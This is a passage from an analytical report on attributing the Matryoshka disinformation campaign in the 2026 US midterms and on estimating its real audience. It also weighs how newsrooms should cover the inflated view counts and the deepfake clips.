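The posting hours make a day shift in Beijing or New York unlikely, but they fit one in Helsinki or Berlin as well as one in Moscow. They also may not reflect anyone's working hours. Operators trying to reach European journalists in the afternoon and Americans in the morning would choose the same period wherever they lived, and software could publish the posts while they slept.

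The end of summer time offers a better test. Europe's clocks went back an hour on 25 October 2026 and New York's on 1 November, but Moscow keeps the same time all year. From 25 October, the staff's busiest period should start at 14:00 in Berlin instead of 15:00 if they follow Moscow time, but stay at 15:00 if they follow Berlin time or aim at readers there. From 1 November, the same comparison would distinguish a Moscow schedule from one set for New York mornings.

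ISD's German sample ended on 1 September, before the autumn clock change, so it can't be used to test this. But the operation has been active since 2023, so anyone with older posts could check the previous three autumns. A shift wouldn't rule out Istanbul, because Turkey, like Russia, doesn't change its clocks.

Public holidays could narrow the location further. Russia largely shuts down for the first week of January, while most of Europe and the United States work on the weekdays after New Year's Day. Russia also has a public holiday on 4 November. The German sample contains no Russian public holiday. A regular gap in posting in early January would be better evidence of a Russian workplace than posts on any number of ordinary afternoons.

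The other popular evidence about location, the silence that supposedly followed the drone strikes on Yandex, failed when Graphika counted the accounts.

### What the choice of targets can prove

Maristany de las Casas links the operation to the Kremlin partly by its targets. The two parties the German posts spared, the AfD and BSW, both seek closer ties with Moscow. According to the article, this strengthens experts' suspicions that the Kremlin is behind Matryoshka.

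Sparing both parties is somewhat stronger evidence of a Russian link than sparing one would be. A German far-right activist would have a reason to protect the AfD, but less reason to protect the BSW, which comes from the left. However, besides sharing views on Russia, both parties are hostile to the political establishment and want tighter limits on immigration.

Hostility to the establishment could explain the pattern without any Russian interest. ISD notes that the operation attacked parties with a record of governing at federal or state level. The FDP, for example, received 13 mentions in the posts about Saxony-Anhalt, where it shares power, and none in the posts about the other three regions. If the operation had attacked the FDP for its policy on Ukraine, it could have done so in all four regions. ISD combines the two explanations, suggesting that the operation weakens governing parties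 to help challengers who oppose support for Ukraine.

American targets are less useful for attribution, because many Americans have their own reasons to attack Democrats. The operation's targets included candidates for governor in 29 states, and governors don't decide whether the United States arms Ukraine. Greenfield also notes that none of the first videos seemed to ask anyone to vote Republican, even though a headline about the campaign said they did. The clips fit an attempt to damage the Democrats or discourage their voters.

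Attacks on Republicans who support Ukraine would be stronger evidence of a link to Russia than attacks on Democrats, particularly if the operation spared Republicans who don't support Ukraine. An American opponent of the Democrats would have little reason to make that distinction.

Matryoshka's campaigns taken together are better evidence of who is behind it than its activity in any single election. It has attacked politicians in Germany, Armenia and the United States, and was already targeting candidates for France's 2027 presidential election in August. In early September it spread a false story about German embezzlement from a project to supply Ukraine with 5,000 drones. American partisans would have little reason to spend the summer targeting candidates in Saxony-Anhalt, as would AfD supporters to interfere in Armenian politics. Russian foreign policy is the obvious interest connecting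 these campaigns.

But a shared interest doesn't prove that the Russian government ordered the campaign. A government agency, a company with a state contract, a rich nationalist or a group hoping to attract state money could all choose these targets. The Internet Research Agency, whose staff posed as Americans online during the 2016 election, was formally a private company owned by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with state contracts, and nobody could have learned this from a list of its targets.

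The length of the operation is mild evidence of a paying sponsor. Matryoshka's German campaign also stopped every Friday evening, so someone apparently treats it as a job, since volunteers tend to post in their free time, including weekends. The sponsor could be the state or a private backer.

### Earlier attributions

The researchers who first investigated the operation in detail were cautious about saying who ran it. VIGINUM's 2024 report describes Matryoshka in its subtitle as a "pro-Russian" campaign, and CheckFirst's first report on Operation Overload uses the same term for the people behind that operation. The term describes which side the content takes, so it could apply to a state agency or to a sympathiser in Belgrade.

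Microsoft went further in September 2024. Salon's account of its findings describes Storm-1679 and Storm-1516 as Russian groups "believed to be linked to the Kremlin". Microsoft may have evidence that outside researchers lack, because it runs email and cloud services and can see some of the infrastructure such groups use. But "linked" could mean anything from direct orders to occasional contact.

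Governments have acted more openly against Storm-1516. Days before the 2024 presidential election, the operation released two fake videos of election fraud. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network produces videos falsely depicting 2024 election fraud*, one showed someone destroying postal ballots for Donald Trump in Pennsylvania. The other showed two supposed Haitian immigrants saying they would vote more than once for Kamala Harris in Georgia.

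ABC News' *US officials say video falsely depicting voter fraud in Georgia linked to* quotes a joint statement by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that blamed "Russian influence actors" for the Georgia video. The researcher Linvill connected the video to Storm-1516 from its style and the way it spread. The full attribution therefore combines the agencies' judgement about the country with Linvill's judgement about the operation, and the two are based on different evidence.

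On 31 December 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that it accused of producing election disinformation at the direction of Russian military intelligence. The Treasury also said the centre had manipulated a video to make baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate. This sounds like the story about Walz, although the Treasury named neither him nor Storm-1516.

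Germany has also publicly attributed some of Storm-1516's work, including fake videos about ballots in the 2025 federal election. ISD cites that attribution as a model, and in September 2026 it was still urging the German intelligence services to start the process of attributing Matryoshka. Germany's domestic intelligence service had warned early in the year that Russian operations might turn to local politics, but that general warning did not attribute any particular post.

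A formal government attribution might link named people to whoever pays them, which further analysis of posts can't do. Intelligence services can intercept communications, recruit informants and request records from companies. The public often has to take their findings on trust, but a government that makes a false accusation risks damaging its diplomatic relations, which gives it a reason to be careful.

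### The classified assessment of October 2026

Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, both Democrats, discussed the classified US assessment with reporters on 21 October.

Matishak (2026) reports in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* that two lawmakers said Russia was trying to harm the Democratic Party and weaken voters' confidence in the election. Himes described the Russians as "throwing everything out there" to create a sense of chaos. China was making more targeted efforts, and Iran and North Korea were also active. The assessment found no country trying to hack election systems or change votes.

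Warner and Himes were less definite about the Kremlin's own role. Matishak writes that both hedged on how explicit its actions had been but suggested that it was using American support for Ukraine to divide voters. The Jerusalem Post's *Lawmakers say Russia is targeting Democrats with misinformation* quotes Warner as saying that Russia "is going after Democrats", but he introduced this with "I would argue". It is hard to tell how much of that claim comes from the assessment and how much from Warner's interpretation of it.

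Matishak's account doesn't mention Matryoshka. Meduza's article reports only that US intelligence accuses Moscow in its assessment of using AI to spread disinformation about candidates and the election. The article credits Antibot4Navalny, not US intelligence, with tying the clips to Matryoshka. Meduza's headline seems to make a more specific claim than the article supports, because it describes the celebrity deepfakes and then adds that US intelligence believes Russia is behind "it".

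Warner gave one hint about the content. According to *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked* (Shalev, 2026), he named Talarico and Ossoff as candidates "being dinged" by AI ads. Storm-1516's video had appeared the day before, so his mention of Talarico could refer to either operation. His mention of Ossoff is slightly better evidence of Matryoshka, which had made a fake CBS News clip about Ossoff. Warner could also have meant material from somebody else, since "ads" is an odd word for either operation's posts.

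The assessment deserves some weight even without the evidence behind it. The agencies that wrote it answer to a Republican president, so they had no obvious political reason to conclude that Russia was attacking Democrats. But the two people describing it are Democrats, and nobody outside government can check whether they left out qualifications.

The agencies said much less in public than they had in 2024. CISA did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the Talarico and Brown videos. Shalev found no statement naming Russia from the director of national intelligence, the FBI or CISA as of the evening of 2 November, the day before the election. The classified assessment apparently concluded that Russia was involved, so the agencies' silence isn't evidence that it wasn't. But voters had to rely on the lawmakers' summary and the work of outside researchers.

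### Russia's denial

The Stochastic Parrot's survey of coverage, from 16 October, cites a Kremlin denial reported by the Russian state news agency TASS on 17 July. The denial can't have been a response to the first American clips, which appeared nearly two months later, or to Bloomberg's report, which came three months later. The survey found no Russian response to the report on Matryoshka.

The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately reply when the Associated Press asked about the Senate videos later that month. MPR News notes that the embassy has previously denied interfering in American elections.

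A general denial does little to settle the question, because Russia would probably issue one whether or not it was responsible. A specific answer would be more useful. If the Kremlin claimed, for example, that a private company ran the operation without its knowledge, investigators could look into the company.

### Who ordered the false views

The timing of the views points to the operators or someone working closely with them, but it doesn't reveal the buyer's nationality or employer.

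State funding for Matryoshka would not prove that the state ordered the views. ISD warns that media attention can show the operation's funders that it is still relevant, and large view counts could do the same. A contractor who has to report results might spend a few euros per post to make a failed campaign look successful. In that case, the false numbers would be meant to deceive the Russian government, among others, even though it was funding the operation.

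A budget with a line for "views" would suggest that the client knew the views were inflated. A progress report that presents the inflated counts as real readers would suggest that the contractor was deceiving the client.

### How firmly each source words it

News reports often compress all these steps into a phrase of two or three words. The choice of phrase matters, because readers rarely see the evidence behind it:

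| Source | Wording | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, quoted by Political Wire | "Russian disinformation operators" | Russians run the operation, stated as fact |
| Bloomberg, as reported by BFM.ru | Backed by the Russian state | The state supports the operation |
| AFP Fact Check, quoted by The Stochastic Parrot | "appear to be the work of" | The videos probably belong to Matryoshka |
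| Maristany de las Casas, for ISD | "aligned with the Kremlin" | A Russian operation whose aims match the Kremlin's |

AFP and Bloomberg don't necessarily disagree, because AFP's "appear" is about whether the videos are Matryoshka's, while "state-backed" is about who supports Matryoshka. A reader could accept both claims, or be sure that the videos are Matryoshka's but doubt that a state supports the network. AFP's caution is reasonable when outsiders can't compare the account that posted a clip with the network's earlier accounts.

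"Backed" is the strongest of the three descriptions of the state's role. It implies money, direction or protection, and the published evidence doesn't directly show any of these. Bloomberg may have had better evidence from its sources. BFM.ru avoids endorsing the description by adding that the agency "asserts" it, though a Russian outlet has reasons to do so regardless of the evidence.

Broadcasters use similar language about Russian operations in general. Bond (2026), in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*, a report for the American public broadcaster NPR, attributes to researchers the view that "Kremlin-backed groups" are reviving old tactics. That is a fair description of Storm-1516, given the sanctions and the reported documents, but applying it to Matryoshka as well relies on evidence that investigators collected about Storm-1516.

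ISD's term "aligned" fits the public evidence better because it links the operation to Russia without specifying who gives the orders. The language error, the range of targets and Microsoft's judgement all support that link.

Although they sound different, Linvill's "likely" and Graphika's "high confidence" about the Talarico video may reflect almost the same opinion. "Likely" describes how probable a conclusion is, while "high confidence", as US intelligence agencies use it, describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgement. A high-confidence judgement can still be wrong. Neither assessment covers who made the celebrity clips.

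## Estimating the real audience and deciding whether to publish

Some real people probably saw the clips, whoever ordered the false views. X's counter combines real and false views, so researchers have to estimate the real audience from other evidence. Journalists then have to decide whether an audience that small justifies a story.

### Working back from real reactions

A small share of real viewers like, repost or reply to what they see. If monitors know how many reactions are genuine and how often people normally react, they can estimate the number of real views:

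real views ≈ genuine engagements ÷ normal engagement rate

Suppose a clip has five genuine reposts, and one view in 1,000 (0.1%) normally leads to a repost. The clip then had about 5,000 real views, even if X displays 200,000. These numbers are only illustrative. There seems to be no published repost rate for small political accounts on X in 2026, and the estimate depends heavily on the rate:

| Genuine reposts | Real views at 0.02% | Real views at 0.1% | Real views at 0.5% |
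|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 5 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 |

A rate taken from ordinary posts could make the estimate too low or too high. Much of an ordinary post's audience already follows the author, and followers probably react more often than strangers. Matryoshka's posting accounts have hardly any followers, so the same number of reposts may mean a larger audience than the formula gives. But a shocking accusation in what looks like a CNN report may get more reactions per view than an ordinary post, which would mean a smaller audience.

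Such small numbers also vary a lot by chance. Even if 0.1% is exactly right, any audience between about 1,600 and 11,700 could plausibly produce five reposts. A post with no genuine reposts is still informative, because at that rate an audience of more than 3,000 would have less than a 5% chance of producing none.

Purchased reactions cause a bigger error. The German post with 110,200 views had 405 likes. If all the likes were genuine and 1% of views normally led to a like, the post had about 40,500 real views. If somebody had bought 400 of the likes, the estimate would fall to about 500 real views.

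The formula gives an impossible answer for a post from another Russian network. DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) describes the post, which questioned the ceasefire between Israel and Hamas and had over a thousand reposts but only around 8,000 views. At a repost rate of 0.1%, a thousand reposts would require a million views, 125 times as many as X displayed. X's count is an upper limit on the views within X, so the reposts can't all have come from an ordinary audience.

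Reposts are still a better starting point than likes, because a monitor can remove accounts that also promote cryptocurrency schemes or the operation's other clips, then estimate the audience from the remaining reposts. The estimate should be a range, given alongside the assumed rate.

### Counting what people talk about

Researchers at Clemson University have measured the effect of another Russian operation, Storm-1516, without using view counts. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) present an interview with two of them, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. Their team followed 11 of the operation's false stories about President Zelensky's supposed extravagance, including one claiming that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery.

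Almost nobody had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together before the story appeared, and it is hard to repeat the story without using the word "Cartier". The researchers could therefore take the posts on X that mentioned Zelensky and compare the share that also contained "Cartier" before and after the story's release. In the week after release, an average of about 8% of the posts about Zelensky concerned the new story.

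This method needs only the number of matching posts, which commercial monitoring tools can still provide. The researchers also read a large sample of the posts in full to check that they were interpreting the counts correctly.

Monitors could do the same for the fake CBS News clip about Jon Ossoff's undeclared properties. They would count posts that name Ossoff and mention properties or tax, starting a few weeks before the clip appeared. The total would include posts by bots and fact-checkers, so somebody would have to read a sample. The published findings on the American clips don't seem to include such a count. The 8% figure can't replace one, because Storm-1516 uses influencers with real followers to spread its stories.

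### Published estimates of the audience

Maristany de las Casas concludes that the German posts' direct reach "appears limited" unless the media or others amplify them. The article gives no figure for how many people saw the posts, and its evidence of fake engagement comes from a few examples, so some of the others may have had a larger audience.

In the campaign's first few days, the news channel MS NOW also found little response to the American clips. Greenfield quotes it as saying that the campaign had not gone viral and that its most popular posts drew "just dozens of interactions". If 50 people had reacted to a post, and 1% of views normally led to a reaction, the post would have had about 5,000 real views. The 1% rate is also an assumption.

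The only published figure for the real audience is attributed to Mother Jones, a magazine whose name and logo the operation had copied. According to a machine-written summary in The Stochastic Parrot, the magazine reported that a post with an inflated count had likely reached only a few thousand X users. The summary does not explain how the figure was estimated or make clear which post it refers to.

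It may be the post with the magazine's logo. *Here Comes the Russian Attack on the Midterms*, a Mother Jones newsletter (Corn, 2026), describes that fake, which claimed that the Democratic Party had paid the head of CNN $289 million to promote gender transition among minors. Corn had contacted Antibot4Navalny, which supplied information about the campaign, so the estimate may also have come from that group.

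An estimate of a few thousand viewers is plausible and fits the other evidence. But without seeing the calculation, readers can't tell whether the estimate is based on genuine reposts, an assumed rate or something better. It also covers only one post, and adding up similar estimates for many clips would overstate the number of people reached, because some people would have seen several of them.

A large audience is possible but rare. In an earlier analysis of 135 posts, only one spread widely: the USAID video that Elon Musk reposted. An average across all 135 would hide the difference between that video and the rest.

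### What false views could achieve

Someone might buy views hoping that X's recommendation system would show the post to more people. The ranking code that Twitter released in 2023 scored a post on the likes, replies and reposts it was likely to receive, among other actions, but views alone didn't raise the score. X has changed the system since then. The tactic doesn't appear to have worked for the American clips, which would have kept gaining views after the first hour if the system had started to recommend them.

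The count might also make a clip look popular and therefore more believable. This would work only on people who see the clip, and few people seem to. Corn argues that believability isn't the point, because propagandists try many wild stories to see which ones real users adopt. No published study shows whether the inflated counts made anyone more likely to believe or share these clips.

There is better evidence that the operation wants press coverage, since it directly seeks attention from newsrooms and ISD's analysts think it wants exaggerated headlines. Linvill similarly says that policymakers may react to what they think the public believes.

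But the evidence that the people running the operation want coverage is stronger than the evidence that fake views lead to it. MS NOW covered the American clips while noting that few people had reacted to them. The famous faces and the Russian connection apparently made the clips newsworthy enough.

The views might also be meant to impress the people who pay for the operation. Oremus and Jiménez (2025) report in *A Russian fake news ring was struggling then it targeted USAID* that experts thought the one success probably made the whole campaign a win to its funders. Buying views to impress funders would fit the low price and the lack of viewers, but nobody has published a contract or progress report from Matryoshka confirming this.

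### What X did about the accounts

X announced on Wednesday 14 October, two days before Bloomberg's report, that it had suspended 13,000 accounts linked to foreign influence operations. *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that X connected the accounts to Iran, China and Russia but did not say how many were linked to each country. *X suspende 13 mil cuentas vinculadas a Irán, Rusia y China* (Periódico Zócalo, 2026) adds that X attributed them to three suspected operations.

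X said the networks had used fake accounts to post and amplify political content. Some of the accounts that inflated Matryoshka's views could therefore be among the 13,000. But neither news report mentions Matryoshka or false view counts. X also said the networks had targeted politicians "across the political spectrum", whereas the known American Matryoshka clips attack Democrats.

Monitors could compare first-hour views for clips posted before and after the suspensions. A sharp fall would suggest that X had removed some of the accounts responsible. But the operators could have replaced them cheaply. At the NATO centre's figure of about 1.3 euro cents per account, 13,000 new ones would cost around €170, although older accounts might cost more.

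X also said users could report posts under its "civic integrity" option or request a Community Note, which adds context written by other users. In urgent cases, the company may label posts that break its election rules. These measures can warn people about a clip's content, but they don't correct its view count.

Other researchers had complained about X's inaction two months earlier. Nazari and Smirnova found at least six Matryoshka videos published on 18 August, less than a month before Sweden's election, and reported them in *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*. X had removed most of the posts in ISD's sample in the spring of 2025, but a newsroom that exposes the operation can't assume X will take the posts down.

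### The case for and against publishing

Maristany de las Casas argues that exposure can prepare people to recognise the operation's methods. Publication also gives X a list of posts to investigate and lets other researchers check the findings. ISD's analysts think suspensions and reduced visibility in search results could do a lot to limit the operation's reach. DiResta argues that failed operations are still worth disrupting, since inauthentic networks can build legitimacy if nobody removes them.

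The main argument against publishing is that a story may reach far more people than the fake did. If a clip has had 3,000 real views and a newspaper describes it to 300,000 readers, a hundred times as many people will have heard the accusation. Most will also know that it is false, but some will remember only that a candidate was mentioned alongside a scandal. Coverage can also reassure the operation's funders, as ISD warns.

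Journalists and researchers may become targets too. After NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote about Matryoshka's activity in Moldova, the operation made fakes about NewsGuard. One false claim, described in NewsGuard's *Russia's Latest Target*, was that its editors had received $150,000 to publish the report. Brandy Zadrozny of MS NOW faced similar treatment in September 2026. Shalev infers that operators who make fakes about the people who debunk them expect exposure and don't mind it.

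Exaggerated coverage can itself do damage. DiResta worries that people will use foreign involvement as an excuse to dismiss genuine American opposition, as she says some on the left did with "Russian bots" after 2016. Greenfield used the "dozens of interactions" to mock the coverage of the celebrity videos. A story that presents a small campaign as a major threat to the election is easy to dismiss in this way.

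These arguments support publishing the methods and saying little about the individual accusations. A newsroom can explain that Russian operators combine Cameo footage with cloned voices, and that the view counts are false, without listing what each candidate supposedly did. It has less reason to leave out an accusation once real people are spreading it, because the audience needs to know that it is false.

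### What number to print

DiResta's rule is that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". Her example is the six networks that Twitter exposed before the 2022 midterms. Of the 705,864 tweets they produced, 592,333, or 84%, received no likes.

The number of clips and the number of races they covered measure Matryoshka's effort. The view count is an even weaker measure because it mostly reflects views that somebody bought. None of these figures belongs in a headline as the size of the audience.

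Before the 2024 election, Microsoft wrote that an X post with a fake billboard about Kamala Harris had received over 100,000 views in four hours, as quoted in The Record's *Russia targets Harris campaign fake videos*. The count may have been genuine, but the quoted passage includes nothing to compare it with.

An article about the falsification has to mention the inflated count, but should give the reasons for doubting it in the same sentence. For the German post, it could say that X displayed 110,200 views although the account had two followers and nobody had commented. If the reporter also estimates the audience, a range such as "probably between 1,000 and 25,000" is more honest than a single figure, provided the article explains the assumptions. If there is no sound basis for a range, the article can just say that the real audience is "unknown and probably much smaller".

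### Whether to link, and when to wait

The Insider left out links to the fakes to avoid spreading them, while Lead Stories linked to the posts it examined and to archived copies. An operation that buys views gains little from a few extra clicks, but a link can bring it real viewers and replies. Every CNN-branded video in The Insider's report ended with a call to share it. An archived copy preserves the evidence without adding to the post's view count.

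Editors can also publish the posting times, follower counts and view readings without directing readers to the videos, and give the links privately to other researchers. The Insider could have done this. Graphika took a middle course with a Russian campaign aimed at the 2022 midterms. It reported that the campaign had achieved "minimal traction" and published only a limited number of samples.

Maristany de las Casas says monitors can either follow the operation closely and expose content when it starts to gain traction, or publish earlier to show the operation's weaknesses. According to the article, early publication needs care to avoid amplifying the accusations.

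The best time to publish about an individual clip is usually when it starts to spread outside the network. Reposts by established accounts with no link to the operation are enough evidence of that, as are questions from voters or a comment by the candidate's opponent, but a sudden 200,000 views is not. Musk's repost of the USAID video would have met this test immediately, and so would the spread of Storm-1516's Talarico video through real right-wing accounts.

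Waiting is riskier close to the vote. Corn notes that political operatives like to attack shortly before an election, when the target has little time to respond. Newsrooms can prepare by contacting the candidate, finding the original footage and drafting a short correction. They can then publish it within minutes if the clip spreads, or leave it unpublished if it doesn't.

### Why the election result cannot show an effect

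The Democrats won the midterms on 3 November, but that doesn't show that the videos failed. The videos might have slightly reduced the Democrats' margin, had no effect, or helped them by angering voters who learned about the Russian campaign. A Democratic defeat would have been just as uninformative, since many other things could have caused it.

Democrats were already doing well before the clips could have reached many people. The Insider reported on 14 September that polls gave them a strong chance of winning the House, while the Senate races were closer. Because polls had pointed to a victory since September, a win doesn't show whether the videos raised or lowered the party's margin.

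Other influences were also far larger. Corn mentions Musk's plan to spend $100 million to help Republicans and tens of millions from political groups funded by the cryptocurrency and AI industries. According to The Insider, Donald Trump promised every adult American $5,000 if Republicans kept both houses. No analysis of the election result could separate the effect of a few thousand views of a fake CNN clip from the effects of these other influences.

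An invented example shows how small the effect might be. Suppose 200 clips had 5,000 real views each, each view came from a different American voter, and one in 1,000 of those voters abandoned the Democrats. The party would lose 1,000 votes across dozens of races, or about 0.001% of the more than 100 million votes normally cast. Two ordinary polls, one before the campaign and one after, would each need nearly two million respondents to measure even a change of 0.1 percentage points.

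Comparing the races Matryoshka targeted with those it ignored wouldn't solve the problem. It attacked Democrats in most of the races for governor and the Senate, so there are few untargeted races to compare. The operators may also have picked the closest contests or the best-known candidates, in which case the two groups would have produced different results even if nobody had watched the clips.

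Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment that showed altered clips to randomly chosen volunteers and compared their opinions with those of people who hadn't seen the clips. They would have to tell the volunteers afterwards that the clips were fake. The experiment would measure a clip's effect on someone who watches it, but researchers would still need a reliable audience estimate to judge the effect of the campaign.

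Votes may also be the wrong measure. If the people running the operation mainly wanted to weaken trust in elections or make Americans angrier with one another, they could have succeeded a little without changing any result. Surveys can track trust, but it would be just as hard to separate the clips' effect from that of everything else Americans saw and heard that autumn.
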